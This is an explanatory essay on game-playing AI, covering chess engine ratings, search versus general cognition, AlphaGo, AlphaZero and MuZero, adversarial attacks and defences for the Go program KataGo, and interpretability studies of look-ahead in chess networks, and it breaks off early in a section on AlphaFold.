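In November 2026 Stockfish had a rating of about 3650 on the 40/15 list of the volunteer-run Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), where each engine has 15 minutes for every 40 moves. Banks (2026) explains in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* that the testers adjust this time limit to the speed of a particular desktop processor, and strongly advises readers to look at other lists as well.

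Engine rating lists give quite different numbers for the same program. In February, the *CEGT* list rated Stockfish 18 at 3612 (Schüle, 2026). In September, CCRL's list for games with shuffled starting positions rated it at 4093, behind the engine Reckless at 4101, a gap smaller than the margin of error. The engine tester Pohl (2026) calls his ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, to distinguish them from human ratings.

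Little recent evidence comes from games against people, since nobody expects the human to win. In August 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-highest-rated player in the world, played two games as White against Stockfish 5, which started a pawn down and had no opening book or endgame tables. Stockfish won one game and drew the other. Two games are too few to measure the gap, but engines have improved a great deal since then. Stockfish 14, from 2021, was at least 400 Elo points stronger than a top engine of 2016.

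### Is search a form of general cognition?

Both programs can represent only chess positions and moves, so they lack the broad model of the world that general cognition requires. They also do not learn in any general way. Engineers adjusted Deep Blue's evaluation function, and Stockfish's network stays fixed while it plays, so a blunder in one game does not improve Stockfish's play in the next unless someone changes the program.

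Planning is a better candidate. A program that works out what to do if Black castles, and what to do if Black takes the bishop instead, is planning in a fairly ordinary sense of the word. The method isn't specific to chess. An alpha-beta program must be given four things: a list of the legal moves in a position, the position that results from each move, a test for whether the game is over and who has won, and an evaluation function for positions where it isn't over. Someone could replace these with their equivalents for draughts and leave the rest of the code unchanged. For noughts and crosses, the program wouldn't need the evaluation function. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the board, so it could search every game to the end and never lose.

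Deep Blue's techniques were useful beyond chess. Programs for many games use Schaeffer's improvements to alpha-beta, and chess programs adopted NNUE from shogi.

But search is not fully general, even among games. Minimax assumes two players with opposed interests who can both see the position. In a game with dice, the program has to average over the possible rolls. If some cards are hidden, the program can't determine the exact position, and plain alpha-beta does not apply.

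Strong engines are also less general than the basic algorithm. Like most chess programs, Stockfish checks what would happen if the opponent moved twice in a row, and stops searching a line if its own position would still be very good. This shortcut works because an extra move in chess is nearly always an advantage. In draughts, players often lose because they are forced to move, so the shortcut would lead to bad mistakes. Someone adapting Stockfish's search to draughts would have to remove such parts, and the program would be much weaker until they had tuned replacements.

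Alpha-beta search can plan in any game, but only if a person first gives it an exact description of the game and a way to score positions. It can't produce these itself, and outside games there is often no exact description to give. Someone wording a difficult email to a landlord also thinks about possible replies, but nobody could list them all or say exactly what would follow from each. Deep Blue had one component that a general planner might use, but it lacked the parts that would make that component useful outside chess.

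The method can fail even in a game that meets every formal condition. Go has two players, no chance and no hidden information, but a player has around 250 legal moves in a typical position. In three minutes at Deep Blue's speed, a program with perfect move ordering could search about 13 half-moves deep in chess but only about 8 in Go. Evaluation was the bigger difficulty. A chess program can make a decent start by counting pieces, but the value of a stone in Go depends on groups that may be on the other side of the board, and nobody managed to write a function that judged this well.

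## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned by self-play

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a group stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they remove the whole group. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, and much of the game depends on which groups will live, because the player who controls more of the board wins.

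Programmers failed to write a good evaluation function for Go. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes this to concepts such as influence, territory and the survival of groups, which depend on the whole board. Strong players judge these things well but often explain a move by saying that it feels right or makes a good shape. Newell and Simon had supposed that intuition consists largely of rules of thumb. If so, the rules for Go were hard to extract, since no scientist found any that worked, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Many people therefore expected Go to need something like human intuition, and a computer victory over a professional seemed at least a decade away when Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) announced one in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*.

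### Monte Carlo tree search

A program can avoid the evaluation problem by playing a position out to the end many times with random moves. If Black wins 60 of 100 playouts, the position is probably good for Black. This method requires only the rules. It produced superhuman play in backgammon and Scrabble but only weak amateur play in Go. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, uses the results of earlier playouts to decide which moves to study further, and it brought Go programs to strong amateur level.

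AlphaGo added a policy network to propose moves and a value network to judge positions. Each of its simulations has four steps:

1. Selection: the program starts from the current position and follows moves it has already explored, picking the one with the highest score each time, until it reaches a position at the edge of what it has explored.
2. Expansion: it adds this position to its tree, and the policy network gives every legal move there a probability.
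3. Evaluation: the value network estimates the result from the new position. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of one fast playout.
4. Backup: the program adds the evaluation to the running average of every move on the path that led there.

The score in the selection step is

score = Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and T is the total for all moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores, and AlphaGo used 5. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position with three moves:

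| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.20 | 5 × 0.6 × 10 / 71 = 0.42 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.3 | 20 | 0.05 | 5 × 0.3 × 10 / 21 = 0.71 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | −0.30 | 5 × 0.1 × 10 / 11 = 0.45 | 0.15 |

Move A has the best average, but the program selects B because it has tried B much less often than the policy network's probability for that move would justify. Suppose the value network scores the new position at +0.26 and the playout ends in a loss, scored as −1. The evaluation is the average of the two, −0.37, which lowers B's average from 0.05 to 0.03. If B's average stays at 0.03, the program simulates B four more times before returning to A.

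On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side. When its time runs out, it plays the move with the most simulations, because a move with few simulations can have a high average by luck.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs on an online Go server, and it predicted correctly 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself until it won more than 80% of its games against the original. The value network learned to predict the winner from another 30 million positions. Each position came from a different self-play game, because the network memorised the results when it trained on many positions from the same game.

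The network trained to imitate human players worked better in AlphaGo's search than the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves, while self-play trained the other network to favour a single best move. Training the networks took about a month in total on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

AlphaGo's strength depended on search as well as its neural networks. In tests against other Go programs, the policy network alone rated about 1500 Elo, the strongest rival program rated 1929, and the full AlphaGo program on a single machine rated 2890. In October 2015 a larger version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though Fan won two of five faster informal ones. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, 4–1.

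AlphaGo still had a lot of human help besides the games it imitated. It had an exact simulator of Go, the rule for scoring a game, and networks designed for a grid. Its input was 48 sheets of numbers, each the size of the board, which included the liberties of every group and whether a "ladder", a long zigzag chase, would end in a capture. A separate program worked out the ladders.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used no human games, playouts or ladder inputs, and a single network replaced the separate policy and value networks. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes how the program started from random moves and learned only by self-play.

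It may seem odd that a program could learn anything from playing badly against itself. But even nonsense games end, and the rules determine who won. The network first learns to recognise positions close to the end that are nearly won, which improves the search a few moves earlier, and so on back through the game. The search also makes better choices than the network alone. If the network gave a move a 30% chance and the search spent 60% of its simulations on it, training pushes the network's figure towards 60%. The improved network then guides a better search. In symbols, training reduces

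(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result of the game, v is the result the network predicted, π is the share of simulations each move received, and p is the probability the network gave it. A further small term keeps the network's weights from growing too large.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulations and about 0.4 seconds per move, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). At around 200 moves a game, that is about 12 years of continuous play, which DeepMind fit into three days by running many games at once. AlphaGo Zero then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After 40 days of training, it also outperformed Master, a later version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world number one, as DeepMind (2017) reported.

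AlphaGo Zero kept AlphaGo's simulator, scoring rule and grid, but took a simpler input of 17 board-sized planes showing each player's stones over the last eight positions and whose turn it was. DeepMind also turned each position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting the board, which does not change the meaning of a Go position.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go with almost the same settings. AlphaZero dropped the rotations and reflections, which don't work in chess because pawns only move forward. Each game had its own separately trained network, so the chess network could not play Go.

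For each of chess, shogi and Go, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) generated the self-play games and 64 newer ones trained the network. Chess took 9 hours and 44 million games, shogi 12 hours and 24 million, and Go 34 hours and 21 million. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours, but that speed owed more to the hardware than to quick learning, because nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years of work for one chip. AlphaZero also played far more chess than a person could, since ten games a day for fifty years is fewer than 200,000.

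In 100-game matches, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo, a champion shogi program. It also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 at Go. Its 64% score against Stockfish corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, but the conditions probably favored AlphaZero. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing results while it examined 70 million positions a second. At one minute per move, that is about a quarter of a byte for each of 4.2 billion positions.

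AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging scores during its search helped it. Alpha-beta search passes a single wrong score up the tree if that score makes a line look best, whereas Monte Carlo tree search averages many scores, which tends to cancel out their errors if those errors are unrelated.

Silver and colleagues listed everything they had built into AlphaZero. It knew the rules perfectly and used them in its search to work out the position after each move, detect the end of the game and score it. Its inputs and outputs matched the board and the ways the pieces move, including details such as castling rights. It also had the typical number of legal moves in each game, which set how much randomness to add during training, and a limit on game length. None of this is strategy, so "no domain knowledge except the rules" is a fair description.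 But the rules of a game like chess are substantial knowledge, because they are enough to simulate the game perfectly.

MuZero searches without using the game's rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes a program that turns the current position into a list of numbers and learns to predict how each move would change the list. It plans entirely with these lists, which need not correspond to real boards as long as they lead to accurate predictions of moves and outcomes. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman level at all three board games and outperformed earlier programs on a collection of Atari video games, where it had no exact rules to search with.

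During training, MuZero still needed a simulator with the real rules to supply the current position and the legal moves, and to determine when the game was over and who had won. For each board game, 1,000 TPUs generated the training games.

### How a weak program beat KataGo

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest openly available Go program. It learns much as AlphaZero does, with some additional inputs and training methods that reduce the computation needed. By 2022 it had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days.

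Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. The adversary's first successful strategy relied on little more than a scoring technicality. In Go a player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The adversary got KataGo to pass when the computer scoring rules gave the adversary more points, although a human would have considered KataGo the winner. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

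A new adversary trained against this patched version found a much more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring but fails to. Its value network typically gives it a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and this estimate often drops only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

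KataGo lost 97% of games to a cyclic attack when it ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. With 10 million simulations, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacking program took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary. *Human games*, from the researchers' collection of game records, shows a novice beating the earlier passing adversary by more than 250 points.

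People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player and one of the researchers, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, Go programs that other teams trained separately.

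### Three defences

In response, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, from December 2022. This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 KataGo network that used 32 simulations. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network, even when the network used 4,096 simulations.

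In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small local patches, while a vision transformer lets every part of the board directly influence every other part. They trained the transformer from scratch by self-play to roughly the level of the best humans.

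| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
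| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed, but to different degrees. The attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 simulations, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round network, but 4% when that network used 4,096 simulations. Attacks also needed more computing against the defended networks, although the new attacker still used less than 5% of the computing that went into the network it beat.

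In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. All the other attacks in the table are variations on the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues also mention a network combining convolution with a transformer, which was more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports tests of this kind of design against the original cyclic adversary.

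### A human wins with two extra stones

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, starting each game with two extra stones. Because of this handicap, the result doesn't show that KataGo is not superhuman, although headlines such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* can give that impression. The Chinese newspaper report 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the advantage at about 17 points. It also says that KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move.

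Shin lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points, and won the third by 11.5, according to the Korean report *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). Both winning margins were smaller than his head start, which suggests that he would have lost an even match, though this is only a rough guide because a player who is ahead plays safely instead of trying to win by more. In the second game, Shin closed off parts of the board early and avoided fights, a strategy unrelated to the cyclic attack.

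KataGo is therefore probably still superhuman in even games against people who play ordinary Go, but in 2022 it was not superhuman against someone who knew about the ring. Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies of the attacks, told Scientific American that the researchers had started to qualify "superhuman" with "typically".

### A missing concept or an ordinary blind spot

The attacks may show that KataGo's network never learned what a living group is, only a rule that works for nearly every group in normal play. Rings are rare enough in self-play that training does not correct the rule. Wu has suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is alive by a local method that does not extend to larger groups. This method might fail on a ring because information about liberties could travel all the way round and be counted twice. The transformer's failure suggests that convolution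 is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. If both players misjudge rings in the same way, neither will attack one, so training will not correct the mistake.

This would also explain why a large amount of search helps so little. Averaging cancels errors when some scores are too high and others too low, but if the value network wrongly scores nearly every position in a line as a win for the ring's owner, averaging more scores gives the same wrong answer.

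The alternative is that every learner, including humans, has blind spots, because Go is too complex for anyone to play perfectly. The comparison with people is also unfair to KataGo in one respect, because nobody can hold a professional's play fixed and spend 2,000 GPU-days looking for a flaw. A similar search might well find positions that reliably fool professionals.

All players surely have blind spots, but people and KataGo recover from them differently. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the cyclic attack, and that its versions differ only subtly to humans and are about equally hard to defend against. Wu kept adding positions from new versions of the attack to KataGo's training, but the May 2024 network still lost most of its games to a version with a larger ring. This would be expected if the network had learned to recognise particular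 shapes but not the idea they share. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay, suggests more hopefully that KataGo may almost have the right concept, with one or two bugs that further training could remove. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. A few channels in one layer of the network responded very differently to a ring and to the same stones with a gap, and training against the attack changed those same channels. By 2024, however, further training had not removed the problem.

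None of this means that a program needs general cognition to judge rings correctly. Any Go simulator can trace a connected group exactly, since it has to remove the group when its last liberty is filled, and a better training method might teach a network to do this. General cognition helped the human player. Pelrine exploited KataGo's weakness much as Davis thought Kasparov had exploited Deep Blue's in 1996, although another narrow program had found KataGo's weakness first.

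## What a chess network computes inside

Researchers have studied the internal workings of chess networks in much more detail than those of KataGo. They wanted to know whether a very strong network plans, uses concepts that human players would recognise, or only matches positions to patterns from its training. This is rarely clear from its moves alone, because any of the three could produce a good move.

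### Probes and patches

A neural network processes a position in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of the activations.

A linear probe tests what information a network's activations hold. For example, to find out whether one layer records that White can capture Black's queen, researchers run thousands of positions through the network, label each one yes or no, and look for a weighted sum of that layer's activations that predicts the label. If the sum also works on new positions, the layer holds the information in an easily readable form, although the network may not use it.

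Activation patching tests whether a chess network uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the network on a position and on a near copy with one piece changed so that a different move is best. They then run the original position again, replacing a small group of activations with the values from the copy. If the network's move preferences change a lot, they depended on something in that group.

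### Human concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) probed AlphaZero's network throughout its training. AlphaZero learned only by self-play, so it could not have copied any concepts from human games. The researchers trained probes to predict chess concepts from the network's layers. Some concepts, such as king safety and mobility, came from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, and the researchers defined 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They also trained probes on the raw description of the board. Where a probe on a later layer predicted a concept better than the probe on the raw board, the network had computed something about that concept.

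AlphaZero trained for a million steps, and many concepts started to become readable after about 32,000. The probe for Stockfish 8's overall score did badly until about 16,000 steps, but by 64,000 it explained more than three quarters of the variation. AlphaZero's opening play changed rapidly in the same period. Early in training, its estimates of who was winning mostly followed the count of pieces, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run gave very similar results. Many of the concepts that never became readable involved pawns.

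In 12 of the probe's largest errors, the score it read from AlphaZero's network was much better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore this because Stockfish's search will follow the capture. AlphaZero's network apparently took the capture into account without searching. Its activations also showed whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead. They acknowledge that a probe may detect something that is merely correlated with the concept.

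### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero might also have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for them by comparing the line of play AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. For each comparison, they found a weighted sum of activations that was higher all along the preferred line than along the rejected ones, and treated it as a candidate concept.

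They then kept only the concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero mostly lacked but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could describe those concepts about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

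| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

Together the four grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is a substantial gain for players of their standard, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles in the last round or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. One player showed no improvement on a concept that involved gaining space while a pawn behind, finding AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missing it in a later puzzle.

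The concepts were also partly familiar. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a weakening pawn move, which Schut and colleagues note is a known idea. Unusually, the weakness made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's plans "not natural", and Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero combines known ideas without the rules of thumb that guide human players.

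### Grandmaster strength without search

AlphaZero normally combines its network with a search, so its results don't show how well a network can play alone. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's evaluations of about 15 billion positions, each made in 50 milliseconds. During a game, the program plays the legal move the network rates highest, without searching through replies.

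The network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles. Its Lichess rating was 2895 in fast games against humans but only 2299 in the site's separate pool of programs. In a tournament, it was again rated 2299, while its teacher, Stockfish, was rated 2711 with 50 milliseconds per move. By the Elo formula, the network would score about 9% against Stockfish at that setting.

This skill transfers poorly. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the same network drops to near amateur level when the back-row pieces start in shuffled order. Stockfish handles such positions much better, probably because its search can calculate the consequences of unfamiliar arrangements from the rules.

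In other cases, learned judgement does better than a huge search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela Chess Zero, the AlphaZero-style engine, drew against Stockfish by building a fortress, an arrangement that a stronger side cannot break through. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated itself 7 pawns ahead, and it continued to evaluate the game as a win for over 100 moves. Leela also searched, but it used a transformer network to judge the positions.

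In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) started from a small version of Meta's Llama, a general language model, and trained it on the chess positions that Ruoss and colleagues had published. Llama processes text from left to right, which is awkward for chess because a piece at the end of the board's description may attack one at the beginning. The model still reached an estimated rating of 2630, close to the 2680 of a network that the team trained from scratch without the left-to-right restriction.

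The estimate comes from games against deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish and a single training run, and Junkin and Nathanson say that it isn't equivalent to a FIDE rating. It also doesn't show that Llama's general knowledge helped much. Before the chess training, the model chose Stockfish's best move in about 0.6% of positions, which is worse than picking at random from the legal moves listed in the prompt. After the training, it chose the best move 58% of the time. Llama outperformed a smaller language model that received similar training, but this could be because Llama is larger or because its earlier training was better.

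### Look-ahead inside Leela

Leela's policy network has a Lichess rating above 2600 without a separate search, but it could be doing something like a search internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine or alter what it stores about a single square.

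In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the rook's later move. The researchers expected to find this information stored on h4, where the rook lands.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" studies 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000, that Leela solved and a weaker version of the network did not. The experiments overwrote Leela's activations one square at a time. In the tenth layer, overwriting the square of the follow-up move lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Among squares with no special role in the puzzle, overwriting even the most influential one would lower it only to about 37%.

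The network's attention heads pass information between squares. One head often passes information from the square of the follow-up move back to the square of the first move. This is one of about 1.5 million such links the network has for each position, yet cutting it would reduce a 50% probability for the correct move to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles.

Other heads follow how the pieces move. A "rook head", for example, links squares along rows and columns. Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from carrying information out of the follow-up square, which should stop the network from working out what the rook would do once it got to h4. In 60% of the puzzles they tried, the odds of the correct first move fell at least as sharply as in the previous experiment. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

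A probe trained to predict the follow-up move from the network's activations was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the result to the player's third and fourth moves in a line, which are the fifth and seventh half-moves. The signal for the fourth move was weak but stronger than in an untrained network. Cruz also found evidence that the network compares alternatives. In puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, disturbing the information about one line's follow-up often made the network more likely to choose the other line.

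These results might still reflect pattern matching. The network may have been trained on so many knight sacrifices followed by rook checkmates that it recognises the whole sequence as a unit, including its final square. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't rule this out. However, the head that carries information back from later moves responds to the same arrangement of moves whether it comes at the start of a line or further on. This is easier to explain if the network has learned a reusable step of look-ahead than if it has stored each sequence separately. The experiment with the rook heads also suggests that the network works out what a piece will do on its new square.

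The network's look-ahead differs from Stockfish's search, which examines one line after another. Lin, Jin and colleagues broke a newer Leela network down into thousands of simpler features and identified those that most affected each candidate move (*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, 2026). On average, the network's top two moves shared only 7% of these features, which suggests that it works on different moves largely in parallel.

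### Solutions that the network discards

The network may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) took the activations from each layer of the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied and fed them directly into its final, move-choosing stage. This showed which move the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer. In a tournament, the version that stopped after the first layer rated about 600, the one that stopped just before the last rated 1670, and the full network rated 2268.

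In thousands of puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first in a middle layer but no longer did by the end. Some of these moves were immediate checkmates. The earlier signs of look-ahead were still present, and a probe could decode the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. Most of the discarded solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

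Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When they altered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had discarded. The same change raised its score on a general set of puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network now failed some that it had solved before.

Lin and colleagues found similar behaviour in the newer network. In one position, White could deliver checkmate with the queen in one move, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. When they removed a white pawn that had no part in the checkmate, the probability rose to 91.7%. They traced the earlier low probability to features concerned with defence. A human player who had noticed the checkmate would play it, so look-ahead seems to be one of several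 influences on these networks' moves.

### Planning without general cognition

Leela's look-ahead is specific to chess. It runs through attention heads that follow the movements of knights, bishops and rooks, and the network's designers built in a list of the squares that pieces can reach from each square. The network outputs chess moves and an estimate of the result, so it has no way to represent a plan about anything else. The old argument that chess needs general intelligence assumed that faculties such as planning are not specific to chess. But a system limited to chess can plan, so finding planning inside a system is not evidence of general cognition.

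A network can have a real internal model of the world that covers only a chessboard. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes work by Adam Karvonen on a network that learned chess only from written lists of moves. The network was never given a board, but it learned to represent one and to use that representation to choose moves.

Stockfish plans explicitly and is just as narrow, so the old argument would still fail even if a few half-moves of look-ahead, which later layers sometimes ignore, were too little to count as planning. A better objection is that Leela's network learned to predict the results of searches that a program had already carried out, so it may have learned a compressed version of a method that people wrote. Jenner and colleagues also suspect that chess favours look-ahead unusually strongly, and networks trained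 on other tasks may not develop it.

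## How AlphaFold predicts protein structures

The networks inside AlphaZero and Leela learned from games, which a computer can produce without limit because the rules determine every result. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its training examples can't be produced in the same way, because no program can quickly calculate a protein's true shape to check a prediction.

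### Proteins and their possible shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty kinds, so biologists can write any protein as a string of letters. Many chains are a few hundred amino acids long. In the cell the chain folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. An antibody, for example, works because part of its surface fits part of a virus.

If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could sit at just three angles to its neighbour, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. A computer that checked a billion billion shapes every second would need more than 10^22 years to check them all. Many real proteins fold in less than a second, so they can't be trying shapes at random. This puzzle is called Levinthal's paradox, after the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal. The forces between the atoms pull the chain towards a low-energy shape,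 much as a ball rolls down into a valley.

Chess programs cope with a similarly huge number of possibilities by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions they reach. Scientists worked for decades on the equivalent for proteins, which is to calculate the energy of candidate shapes. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that this proved hard because simulating the molecules takes too much computing even for medium-sized proteins, and because the formulas for the forces are not accurate enough.

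Laboratories can measure a protein's structure, but this can take months or years for a single protein. By 2021 they had measured the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Their measurements covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

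### The CASP blind test

Every two years since 1994, researchers have tested their methods in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Laboratories that are about to publish a protein's structure send its sequence to the organisers, research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structure. Before CASP, people usually tested their methods on structures that were already public. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that this can bias predictions towards the known result, even when researchers are careful.

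CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one and work out what percentage of the amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula as

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

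where P1 is the percentage within 1 Å, and so on. If the four percentages are 50, 80, 95 and 99, the score is 81. A perfect prediction scores 100.

DeepMind first entered the CASP competition in 2018 and won. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that for the hardest proteins, which had no known structure to use as a model, AlphaFold's summed score was 52.8 and the next group's was 36.6. For the 2020 round, CASP14, DeepMind replaced this system with a completely different one, AlphaFold 2.

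### From sequence to structure

AlphaFold 2 first uses standard tools to search billions of sequences for proteins that resemble the target, mostly from other organisms, and to line them up so that matching positions are in the same column. It can also use a few laboratory-measured structures of similar proteins, if any exist.

The lined-up sequences contain evidence about shape because positions that touch tend to mutate together. Suppose position 12 holds a positively charged amino acid and position 80 a negatively charged one, and the attraction between them helps hold the protein together. A mutation that makes position 12 negative will damage the protein unless position 80 becomes positive. If the two positions change together across hundreds of species, they are probably neighbours in the folded protein, even though they are 68 positions apart in the chain.

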